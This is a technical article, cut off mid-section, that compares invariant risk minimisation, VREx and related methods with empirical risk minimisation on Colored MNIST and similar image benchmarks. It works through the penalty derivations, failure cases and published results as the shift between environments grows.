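# Invariant risk minimisation and related methods against empirical risk minimisation as distribution shift grows, measured on controlled image benchmarks

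## Background: environments, spurious features and two ways a shift can grow

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a machine-learning model. It adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over all training examples, where the loss measures the error on one example. ERM relies on the assumption that the examples the model is used on come from the same probability distribution as its training examples. A distribution shift is any departure from this assumption, and it can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model trained with ERM.

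Several methods aim to improve accuracy under shift by also using the group each training example came from. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn features for which a single classifier is optimal in every group. VREx penalises differences in average loss between groups, while CAD and CausIRL make the distribution of the model's internal features similar across groups. Researchers often compare these methods with ERM on controlled image benchmarks, small datasets in which the experimenter sets the type and size of the shift.

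### Environments and invariant features

An environment, or domain, is a group of examples collected or generated under one set of conditions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) lists location, time and experimental conditions as possible ways environments can differ, and illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pasture, and 90% in another's. A network trained on both sets together can do well by labelling green landscapes as cows, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

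The green background is a spurious feature: it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes from one environment to the next. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, because its relation to the label stays the same. In symbols, a feature $\Phi(X)$ of the input $X$ is invariant if, for any two environments $e$ and $e'$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=z] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=z]$$

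for every value $z$ that occurs in both, where $Y$ is the label.

ERM makes no use of the division into environments. If environment $e$ supplies $n_e$ examples $(x_i^e, y_i^e)$, and $n$ is the total number, ERM chooses the model $f$ that minimises

$$R_{\text{ERM}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e} \ell\big(f(x_i^e),\, y_i^e\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. Moving an example from one environment to another leaves this sum as it was. Ordinary practice often discards the division even earlier. The handwritten digits of the NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST, the popular dataset drawn from it, shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixtures of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys the information about which patterns hold from writer to writer.

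The invariance methods have a more demanding target than the average. Write $R^e(f)$ for the expected loss, or risk, of model $f$ in environment $e$. The aim is a low value of

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

the risk in the worst of all the environments that might occur, including ones absent from training. (OOD stands for "out of distribution".) Nobody can compute this quantity from training data. Each method replaces it with something measurable on the training environments, usually the ERM loss plus an invariance penalty, a term that grows when the environments differ in some chosen respect.

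### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Training and test data can differ in two ways that call for different remedies. In correlation shift, the strength of a feature's association with the label changes, but the feature's values are familiar from training. For example, red digits might mostly have the label 1 in training and the label 0 at test. The model has seen many red and green digits, and only the relation between colour and label has changed. In diversity shift, the test data contain feature values that were rare or absent in training. This happens when a classifier is trained on clean digits and tested on digits with heavy pixel noise, as in the NoisyMNIST benchmark.

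The distinction and its formal version come from Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*. They assume that some features of an image fix its label by a rule that never changes, and that the remaining features have no causal part in it: an aeroplane is an aeroplane whatever its colour, parked or flying. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probability functions of the training and test data, and let $z$ range over the values of those remaining features. Ye and colleagues put the values that occur on only one side into a set $S$, and the values that occur on both sides into a set $T$. The two shifts are then

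$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to feature values that are rare in either dataset.

Diversity shift and correlation shift overlap with two older terms, covariate shift and concept shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. Concept shift is a change in that probability. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that affects both the labels and some of the features.

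The type of shift matters because invariance alone may not help under pure covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), the paper that introduced VREx, argues that the whole input already has a fixed relation to the label in this case, so every predictor counts as invariant and a method that only demands invariance has nothing to remove. Such a method should not be expected to beat ERM there. The argument is sound for an ideal learner, but real networks have limited data and capacity, and two networks with equal accuracy on clean images may use different features, some of which survive noise better than others. Experiments are needed to show how much these differences matter.

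### Colored MNIST

The standard benchmark for correlation shift is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the grey digits of MNIST in four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label according to its digit: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, then flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is the colour flip rate: 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments, 0.9 in the test environment.
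4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Digit shape is the invariant feature because it agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is spurious because its agreement with the label changes, from 90% and 80% in the two training environments to 10% at test.

The label noise in step 2 (not pixel noise) makes the task hard. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly, colour would be right in only 80% or 90% of training images, and a model that minimised training error would use shape. The order of the steps also matters because colour is based on the label after the random flips, so it carries information about the flips that shape lacks.

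*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) still uses the same setup, with training rates of 10% and 20% and a test rate of 90%.

### Where colour and shape cross

A classifier that uses only colour, predicting 1 for red and 0 for green, has an accuracy of 1 minus the colour flip rate. One that uses only shape has an accuracy of 75% whatever the flip rate.

| Colour flip rate | Colour only | Shape only | Shape minus colour (points) |
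|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (training) | 90% | 75% | −15 |
| 0.2 (training) | 80% | 75% | −5 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | +25 |
| 0.9 (test) | 10% | 75% | +65 |

Colour and shape disagree with the label equally often at a colour flip rate of 0.25. Below that rate, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so a classifier that ignores colour loses accuracy. At 0.5, colour carries no information about the label. Above 0.5, it becomes informative again with its meaning reversed, and a classifier that predicted 0 for red would score 90% on the standard test environment. The training data don't support this reversed rule, which would score 10% and 20% in the two training environments. Shape is the safe choice in the worst case because its 75% accuracy does not depend on the environment.

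ERM chooses colour. Suppose the two training environments are the same size, so that the pooled colour flip rate is 0.15. Colour is then right on 85% of the pooled images and shape on 75%. Given the label, errors in shape and errors in colour are independent, which fixes the share of each combination:

| | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape right** | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| **Shape wrong** | 21.25% | 3.75% |

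When both features point to the same label, a classifier gains nothing by predicting the other label. The features disagree on 32.5% of images, and colour is right on about 65% of those (21.25% of all images). The classifier with the fewest training errors therefore follows colour whenever the two conflict. It makes the same predictions as the colour-only classifier, so it has the same accuracy at every flip rate in the first table.

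Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, confirm this with an exact calculation. They reduce each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, write the two labels as +1 and −1, and compute the ideal ERM predictor under squared loss. Its output is 0.89 when shape and colour both indicate +1, and −0.31 when shape indicates +1 and colour −1. Shape affects how confident the prediction is, but colour determines its sign. On the reversed test set, where the flip rate is 0.9, the predictor is wrong 90% of the time and its loss is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for a predictor that uses only shape and 0.5 for one that outputs zero for every image.

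This analysis assumes an ideal learner with unlimited data. A trained network can memorise individual images or learn shape imperfectly, so measured accuracies differ somewhat from those in the table.

### Two ways a shift can grow

In this literature, "larger distribution shift" can mean either a greater distance between the training and test data or greater differences among the training environments. Experimenters can vary either one while holding the other fixed, and the two affect ERM differently.

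One way to increase the shift is to move the test environment further from the training environments. The training flip rates stay at 0.1 and 0.2 while the test rate rises, so the trained models stay the same and only the test gets harder. The ideal ERM classifier loses one percentage point of accuracy for every 0.01 added to the test flip rate, while the accuracy of a shape classifier stays flat. If colour is the feature in the formula of Ye and colleagues and the two labels are equally common, correlation shift equals the difference between the pooled training flip rate and the test flip rate. This difference is 0.75 for the standard benchmark.

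If the noise level is the feature, diversity shift cannot distinguish moderate pixel noise from extreme noise when neither level occurred in training, because both give the maximum value of 1. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, instead use an ordered scale of shift degrees. The numbers on this scale indicate only order, and for noise they increase with its standard deviation. Li and colleagues criticise benchmarks that test at a single degree, because many different curves could connect one score on training-like data to one on shifted data. The same criticism applies to testing Colored MNIST only at 0.9, where the shape classifier leads by 65 points, since it would trail by 5 points at 0.2.

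**Difference among the training environments.** Here the test environment is fixed and the training environments vary. Consider three pairs of training flip rates: 0.15 and 0.15, 0.1 and 0.2, and 0 and 0.3. With environments of equal size, all three pairs give the same pooled data, so the ideal ERM classifier is the same for all three and follows colour. The pairs differ greatly for a method that compares environments, because the colour-only classifier's error rate in each environment equals the flip rate, while the shape-only classifier's is 25% everywhere. An invariance penalty can only act on such differences between environments, and the first pair has none. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that if every training environment has the same shortcut correlation, the data do not show that the shortcut is unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise note that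 two random subsets of one large dataset do not make two useful environments.

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, study this kind of growth by comparing training rates of 0.1 and 0.5 with the usual 0.1 and 0.2. (In the construction above, colour is independent of the label at a flip rate of 0.5 and determines it completely at 1.0, although they describe 1.0 as the rate that makes colour independent.) Their comparison raises both the difference between the environments, from 0.1 to 0.4, and the pooled flip rate, from 0.15 to 0.30, which is past the crossing point at 0.25. Colour is then right on 70% of the pooled training images and shape on 75%, so the ideal ERM classifier follows shape without any penalty.

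The two quantities are separate, but invariance methods depend on a link between them. *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark for graph data, states that the shift from training to test may be larger than the shifts among the training environments but should be of a similar kind. *Risk Extrapolation* makes the same assumption. Colored MNIST satisfies it by design because colour varies a little between the training environments and a great deal at test. A dataset collected in the world may not satisfy it, since a feature that stayed constant in training may change later. Training on environments where colour varies gives a method no grounds for discarding that other feature.

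Experiments on DomainBed, a test-bed that covers seven image datasets, showed in 2020 that carefully implemented ERM could match or exceed many of the specialised methods. Calculation shows that an invariance method could beat ERM by a very large margin on Colored MNIST, but only when the test flip rate is well above 0.25 and the training environments differ enough to reveal that colour is unstable. No such calculation is available for pixel noise. The question is therefore which kind of growth (a longer distance from training to test or larger differences among the training environments) and which type of shift (correlation or diversity) allow an invariance method to beat ERM.

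## Invariant risk minimisation: the objective, its practical form and where it fails

IRM turns the idea of an invariant feature into a training objective. Arjovsky and colleagues divide the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network, $w$ could be the last layer and $\Phi$ everything before it. The aim is to find features for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

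$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, and $w\circ\Phi$ applies $w$ to the output of $\Phi$. Without the constraint, the objective is the same as ERM on environments of equal size.

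In Colored MNIST the constraint excludes colour. If $\Phi$ keeps only the colour of the digit, the best classifier gives a red digit a 90% probability of having the label 1 in one training environment and 80% in the other, and no single classifier can output both. The constraint holds if $\Phi$ keeps only the shape, because the best classifier is then the same in both environments. It also holds if $\Phi$ maps every image to the same value, but this gives a higher loss than shape, so minimising the summed loss rules it out.

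The objective is hard to optimise because it has two levels. Checking whether a candidate $\Phi$ satisfies the constraint requires training the best classifier for it in each environment, and every update to $\Phi$ changes those classifiers. Because training a network takes thousands of updates, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty that is quick to compute.

### From the constraint to IRMv1

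The replacement, IRMv1, is derived for linear classifiers with squared error. Let $D(w,\Phi,e)$ measure how far $w$ is from the best classifier in environment $e$. Adding $\lambda D$ to each environment's loss, with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, turns the hard constraint into a soft one.

An obvious choice for $D$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's best classifier, which has a closed form under squared error:

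$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big].$$

Arjovsky and colleagues use a small regression problem to show why this choice fails. The target is $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, where $X_1$ and the noise each have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A second variable, $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$, is a copy of the target with added noise of variance 1. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. $X_2$ is spurious because its weight changes between environments.

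Suppose the representation is $(X_1, cX_2)$, the classifier is $(1, 0)$, and $c$ shrinks towards zero, which fades out the spurious variable. The best classifier's weight on the second component is $0.91/c$ or $0.95/c$, so its distance from $(1, 0)$ grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. The distance then falls to zero at exactly $c=0$, and gradient descent cannot find a minimum like this.

Multiplying through by the matrix removes the inverse and gives

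$$D_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e) = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big]\big\rVert^2.$$

This penalty is smooth, and it is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal in environment $e$. However, it can be reduced without changing any predictions. Halving all the features and doubling $w$ cuts the penalty to a quarter, and repeating this drives it towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by setting $w$ to the number 1 and letting $\Phi$ output the prediction itself. This rules out no predictors, because any rescaling of $w$ can be moved into $\Phi$.

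The expression inside $D_{\text{lin}}$ is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$. Other losses have gradients too, which leads to the general form:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|^2\Big]. \qquad \text{(IRMv1)}$$

The gradient shows whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in environment $e$. If neither would, $w=1$ is the best multiplier there. With small random batches, squaring a single noisy gradient would overestimate the penalty, so "Invariant Risk Minimization" multiplies the gradients of two independent batches from the same environment.

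### The colour example in numbers

The penalty is easy to calculate for two simple predictors under logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Each predictor outputs a logit, the log-odds of label 1.

A colour-only predictor outputs $+a$ for red and $-a$ for green. With a pooled flip rate of 0.15, the best value is $a=\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx 1.73$. Its gradient in an environment with flip rate $p$ is

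$$\nabla_{w|w=1} R^e = a\,\big[0.85-(1-p)\big],$$

that is, $a$ times the difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy. This gives about −0.087 at a flip rate of 0.1 and +0.087 at 0.2. Greater confidence would reduce the loss in one environment and increase it in the other. A shape-only predictor with the logit $\ln 3\approx 1.10$ has a confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 75% in both environments, so both its gradients are zero.

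Summed over the two environments, the loss is 0.845 for the colour-only predictor and 1.125 for the shape-only predictor. The colour-only predictor's squared gradients sum to 0.015, so the penalty adds $0.015\lambda$ to its loss. The shape-only predictor has the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.279/0.015$, or about 19.

Repeating this calculation for the three pairs of training flip rates from the previous section shows how much IRMv1 gains when the training environments differ more. The pooled flip rate is 0.15 for each pair, so the losses stay the same and only the penalty changes.

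| Training flip rates | Gradients of colour-only predictor | Sum of squared gradients | $\lambda$ above which shape beats colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.15 | 0 and 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | −0.087 and +0.087 | 0.015 | 19 |
| 0 and 0.3 | −0.26 and +0.26 | 0.135 | 2.1 |

Tripling the difference between the environments makes the penalty nine times as large.

A network can combine the two features, which makes the outcome less clear-cut. The ideal ERM predictor under logistic loss adds the two logits, $\ln 3$ for shape and 1.73 for colour. Its summed loss is 0.709 and its gradients are about ±0.058, so shape alone does not achieve a lower IRMv1 objective until $\lambda$ reaches about 62. At intermediate values of $\lambda$, the predictor that minimises IRMv1 is a compromise that still uses colour. In practice $\lambda$ is large. Kamath and colleagues report that the original experiments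 drew it at random between 100 and 1,000,000, after an initial phase with $\lambda=1$.

If $\lambda$ is too large, IRMv1 can discard shape as well as colour, because no feature is exactly invariant in a finite sample. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with 25% label noise and colour flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then changed the label noise by up to half a percentage point and the flip rates by similar amounts to imitate sampling error. With the exact environments, the gradient condition leads to the shape predictor. With the altered ones, only a predictor that outputs zero for every image satisfies the condition exactly. For small $\lambda$, IRMv1 gave similar results on both sets, but as $\lambda$ grew it switched abruptly to the zero predictor on the altered set. The chosen $\lambda$ must therefore be large enough to stop the predictor relying on colour but small enough to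 tolerate sampling error in shape.

### The linear theorem and the number of environments

A zero penalty in the training environments is only useful if it implies invariance in environments the model has not seen. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does for linear models under the following assumptions:

- The label is a linear function of some hidden variables $Z_1$ plus noise $\epsilon$, which has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$.
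- The model observes $d$ inputs $X$, a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$. The variables $Z_2$ may depend on both $Z_1$ and the noise in any way, and that dependence may change between environments.
- A linear map can recover $Z_1$ from the inputs.
- For a representation of rank $r$ (one that keeps $r$ independent directions of the input), there are more than $d-r+d/r$ training environments.
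- The environments are in linear general position. For every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]x-\mathbb{E}[X^e\epsilon^e]$, one from each environment, span more than $d-r$ dimensions.

Under these conditions, if a representation of rank $r$ supports one classifier that is optimal in all the training environments, that classifier is also optimal in every other environment of the same family. The proof works by counting dimensions. If a predictor differed from the invariant one by $x$, the optimality condition would require $\Phi$ to map each of the vectors in the last assumption to zero. This is impossible because the null space of $\Phi$ has only $d-r$ dimensions, and the vectors span more than that.

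General position formalises the requirement that environments differ in many ways. Two copies of the same environment contribute the same vector, so they count as one. The condition is mild in one respect, because environments with randomly chosen input correlations satisfy it with probability 1.

The requirement on the number of environments is much harder to meet. With 20 inputs, a representation of rank 10 needs more than 12 environments, and one of rank 1 needs more than 39. Images have hundreds of inputs or more, but Colored MNIST has only two training environments.

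Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, and their experiments support this. In simulated regression problems with 10 causal variables, 10 spurious ones and only three training environments, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in all eight variants, usually by orders of magnitude. They suggest that in many problems no representation can match even two different environments without using the causal features. They had no proof of this, and were unable to extend the theorem to non-linear models. The theorem does not cover Colored MNIST in any case because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, a random flip of the label is not independent additive noise.

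### A zero gradient without invariance

IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling the whole output would reduce the loss. Arjovsky and colleagues noted that a non-invariant predictor might pass this test, but left open whether such a predictor could also have a low enough loss to be chosen. Kamath and colleagues found predictors that do both in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, where the label, shape ($x_1$) and colour ($x_2$) each take the value +1 or −1.

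Let $\alpha$ be the error rate of shape and $\beta$ the colour flip rate, and write $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b=1-2\beta$. Because the problem is symmetric, it is enough to look at predictors of the form $f=s\,x_1+t\,x_2$. Under squared error the gradient is zero when $\mathbb{E}[f^2]=\mathbb{E}[fY]$, which becomes

$$s^2+t^2+2st\,ab = sa+tb.$$

Both sides are linear in $b$. If the equation holds for two different flip rates, it therefore holds for all of them, and the terms with and without $b$ must match separately:

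$$2sta=t,\qquad s^2+t^2=sa.$$

Setting $t=0$ gives the two truly invariant predictors, $s=0$ (always zero) and $s=a$ (shape only). But $t$ need not be zero. The equations also hold for

$$s=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad t=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}},$$

and these predictors use colour. They exist when $a^2>1/2$, which means that shape must be wrong less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%, the mirror image). Under logistic loss the limit is about 7.7%. The 25% label noise of standard Colored MNIST is above both limits, so the best-known test of IRM cannot show this failure.

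Kamath and colleagues' main example has 10% label noise and training flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. Shape is the better predictor in both environments, and ERM already uses it to predict labels. This should therefore be an easier problem than the standard one. The table gives each predictor's output when shape indicates +1, and its squared-error loss (with a factor of one half) at three flip rates.

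| Predictor | Output, colour agrees | Output, colour conflicts | Loss at 0.2 | Loss at 0.25 | Loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The paper reports 0.28 for ERM at 0.9, but the outputs it gives for that predictor lead to 0.30. As $\lambda$ grows from zero, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the one in the last row and uses colour more.

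The predictor in the last row passes the gradient test because two errors cancel. When colour agrees with shape, the average label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, so an output of 0.96 is too high in both. When they conflict, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so an output of 0.29 is too low. The excess and the shortfall add up to zero in each environment when weighted by how often each case occurs and by the size of the output. True invariance would require every output value to match the average label of the examples that receive it, whereas the gradient condition only requires the weighted errors to sum to zero across all output values in each environment.

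Adding training environments with the same label noise would not rule out the extra solution. The condition is linear in the flip rate, so this solution has zero gradient in all such environments, including the one with a flip rate of 0.9, where its loss is more than twice that of shape. With 10% label noise and a very large $\lambda$, IRMv1 selects this solution whenever the average training flip rate is below about 0.28, however far apart the individual rates are. In the logistic example, with 5% label noise and flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the limit is 0.25.

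In this idealised setting, the problem affects the predictor's confidence but not its accuracy. In the formulas above, $s$ is always larger than $|t|$ when label noise is below 14.6%, so shape still determines the sign of the output. The predictor in the last row therefore has 90% accuracy at every flip rate, the same as shape alone, and a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not reveal the problem. Squared error does reveal it, and the loss grows with the shift. Each increase of 0.1 in the test flip rate adds about 0.033 to the loss of the IRMv1 solution, compared with 0.022 for ERM.

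Trained networks reproduced part of this result. Kamath and colleagues trained a fully connected network 100 times on each version of Colored MNIST, with random settings. On the standard version, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the version with 10% label noise, the two had about the same test loss, whereas the ideal calculation predicts that IRMv1 does worse. The predicted gap was easier to see in a network that processed the grey image and the colour in separate branches.

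A classifier that satisfied the original constraint exactly would avoid these false solutions, since only shape and the zero predictor are truly invariant in the two-bit problem. It could still rely on a poor feature when several are invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each have a fixed relation to the label, but one takes an uninformative value more often in some environments than in others. If that feature is informative in all the training environments, IRM selects it because its training loss is lower. In the worst test environment, the feature is uninformative for every input, and the predictor does no better than one that always outputs zero. The other feature has the same loss in every environment.

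### Features that identify the environment

Another gap in the definition of invariance is that it compares the average label in two environments only at feature values that occur in both. If the environments share no feature values, any classifier counts as invariant, and no penalty based on the definition can prevent this. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that neural networks can satisfy the definition in this way by learning features that reveal which environment an image came from.

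Their dataset, CMNIST+, makes that strategy effective. The label is 1 for 90% of images in one training environment and for 10% in the other, so knowing the environment is enough to predict the label with 90% accuracy. The digits are red, green or blue. Most images with label 0 are red in both environments, while most images with label 1 are green in one and blue in the other. A parameter $\rho$ sets how strict this pattern is, and a stricter pattern makes colour more informative about both the label and the environment. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, as in the original benchmark. In the test environment, the two labels are equally common and red mostly goes with label 1.

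The IRMv1 penalty has no effect on a model that recognises the environment perfectly. Such a model could output a logit of $\ln 9$ for every image from one environment and $-\ln 9$ for every image from the other. Its confidence matches its accuracy in each, so both gradients are zero, and its logistic loss is 0.325 per environment, compared with 0.562 for shape. No value of $\lambda$ would give shape the lower IRMv1 objective. Colour in CMNIST+ identifies the environment imperfectly, so the actual incentive to use it is weaker than in this limiting case.

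Guo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with several methods, selected each model by its loss on held-out training data, and averaged test accuracy over ten runs.

| Method | $\rho=0.8$ | $\rho=0.85$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRM with adversarial feature matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Grey images (no colour available) | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

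IRM's accuracy falls to chance at $\rho=0.9$, though it stays more than 20 points above ERM's throughout. Balancing the two labels within each environment did not restore it. These results are consistent with the network having learned to recognise the environment, but accuracy alone cannot show what its features encode.

Larger differences among the training environments do not always help invariance methods, since raising $\rho$ makes the environments differ more and IRM gets worse. Guo and colleagues also built a series of datasets between Colored MNIST and CMNIST+, and IRM's accuracy declined gradually from the first to the second. In the earlier table of colour flip rates, larger differences strengthened the penalty for using colour, and the images gave no clue to their environment because the labels were balanced and each colour was equally common in both environments. The effect of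 a larger difference depends on whether it changes the relation between a feature and the label while the feature's values still overlap across environments, or makes the environments easy to tell apart.

One remedy adds a second penalty that makes the features of each class similar across environments. The adversarial version trains another network to guess the environment from the features and the label, and trains the main network to produce features that prevent this. This adds 12 points at $\rho=0.8$, 13 at 0.85 and nothing at 0.9. Feature matching without the IRM penalty stayed close to ERM, between 25% and 31%, so in this dataset the two penalties work only in combination.

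### Extrapolating the penalty

A large network has a simpler way to reduce the IRMv1 penalty, which is to fit the training data very closely. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* gives this as the reason why IRMv1 and its variants so often fail to beat well-tuned ERM. Suppose the loss summed over the training environments is at most $\delta$, and let $L$ bound how quickly the gradient can change as $w$ changes. Then in every training environment

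$$\big|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|^2 \le 2L\delta.$$

Any model with a very low training loss therefore has a very small penalty, whatever features it uses. On Colored MNIST, neither colour nor shape can bring the loss near zero, because each is wrong on at least a tenth of the images. A network with many more parameters than training examples can still get there by memorising individual images. The penalty is also small when the training environments are so similar that one spurious rule fits them all.

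The proposed remedy has two parts. IRMv1 averages the gradient over an environment and then squares it. The new method squares the gradient of each example and then averages:

$$J_e(\Phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(X^e),Y^e)\big|^2\Big].$$

The penalty $J$ is never smaller than the original penalty, and positive and negative gradients can no longer cancel. It is also linear in the data distribution, so its value for a mixture of environments is the same mixture of the individual values. The penalty can therefore be calculated for imaginary environments without generating any data.

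mm-IRMv1 takes the largest value of $\sum_e\alpha_eJ_e$ over weights that sum to 1 and may be somewhat negative. A negative weight represents an environment that lies beyond the training environments. v-IRMv1 adds the variance of the $J_e$ to their sum, which directly penalises differences between environments. Both ideas come from the paper that introduced VREx, which applied them to the loss itself.

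When labels are noisy, the new quantity is not zero even for the shape-only predictor, because the individual gradients are non-zero. In the colour example, it is about 0.23 in both environments for that predictor, which is still lower and more equal than the 0.28 and 0.49 for the colour-only one. Only a predictor that always outputs zero has zero penalty, so a very large $\lambda$ would push the model towards it.

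One experiment varied how much two training environments differed in a simulated regression problem with five causal and five spurious variables. The table shows the mean squared error in the causal weights, whose true value is 1. Setting them all to zero would give an error of 1.

| Environment parameters | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
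| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

All three methods recover the weights better when the training environments are further apart. The clearest gain is in the middle row. In the top row the variation between runs is larger than the differences between the methods, and in the bottom row even mm-IRMv1 is no better than ignoring the causal variables. Extrapolation can enlarge differences between the training environments, but there is little difference to enlarge when the environments are nearly the same.

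The image experiments used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with far more capacity than these small datasets need. Two of the datasets have colour shifts, while PACS and VLCS contain ordinary pictures in different styles or from different collections.

| Test accuracy | ERM | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9% | 64.7% | 68.1% | 66.8% |
| Colored FashionMNIST | 28.4% | 74.3% | 74.8% | 73.5% |
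| PACS | 76.7% | 75.5% | 75.9% | 72.7% |
| VLCS | 57.7% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 59.0% |
| Average | 48.4% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 68.0% |

The v-IRMv1 variant gains 3.4 points on Colored MNIST, well outside the reported variation of about half a point. This closes a third of the gap to 75%, the highest accuracy possible from shape alone. Its other gains are half a point or less, and on PACS both variants remain below ERM. The more elaborate mm-IRMv1 does worse than IRMv1 on two of the four datasets. The paper attributes this to the maximum in the mm-IRMv1 penalty, which can switch abruptly from one environment to another during training. With a small three-layer network on Colored MNIST, mm-IRMv1 did better than v-IRMv1.

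The training records from Colored MNIST support the diagnosis. Over the last 50 epochs, IRMv1's penalty was close to zero, but its test accuracy stayed below that of both new variants, whose penalties remained higher. So a low training penalty did not reliably indicate invariance at test time.

Several earlier methods address the same weakness. Bayesian IRM (2022) replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers, and another method from that year prunes the network to reduce its capacity to memorise. BLOC-IRM (2023) returns to the two-level problem with a simpler lower level. Adding the variance penalty to Bayesian IRM raised its accuracy on Colored MNIST from 66.5% to 69.0%, the highest in the comparison. Adding it to BLOC-IRM left accuracy on the same benchmark almost unchanged, at 67.0% with the penalty and 67.2% without it.

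## VREx: making the risk equal across environments

VREx (variance risk extrapolation) compares the losses in different environments, whereas IRMv1 compares environments through the gradient of the loss. The VREx penalty is zero when a model does equally well in every training environment. The method dates from 2020, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) is the final published version. VREx assumes that differences among the training environments show how the data can change, and that the test environment may lie further out in the same direction. In Colored MNIST, the colour flip rate goes from 0.1 to 0.2 in training, so training should prepare the model for a rate of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9.

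### Extrapolating beyond the worst training environment

An older approach, robust optimisation, minimises the loss in the worst training environment. This isn't enough for Colored MNIST, because a colour-only classifier is wrong on 20% of images in its worst training environment and a shape-only classifier on 25%. Minimax REx (MM-REx) extends the approach by allowing negative weights:

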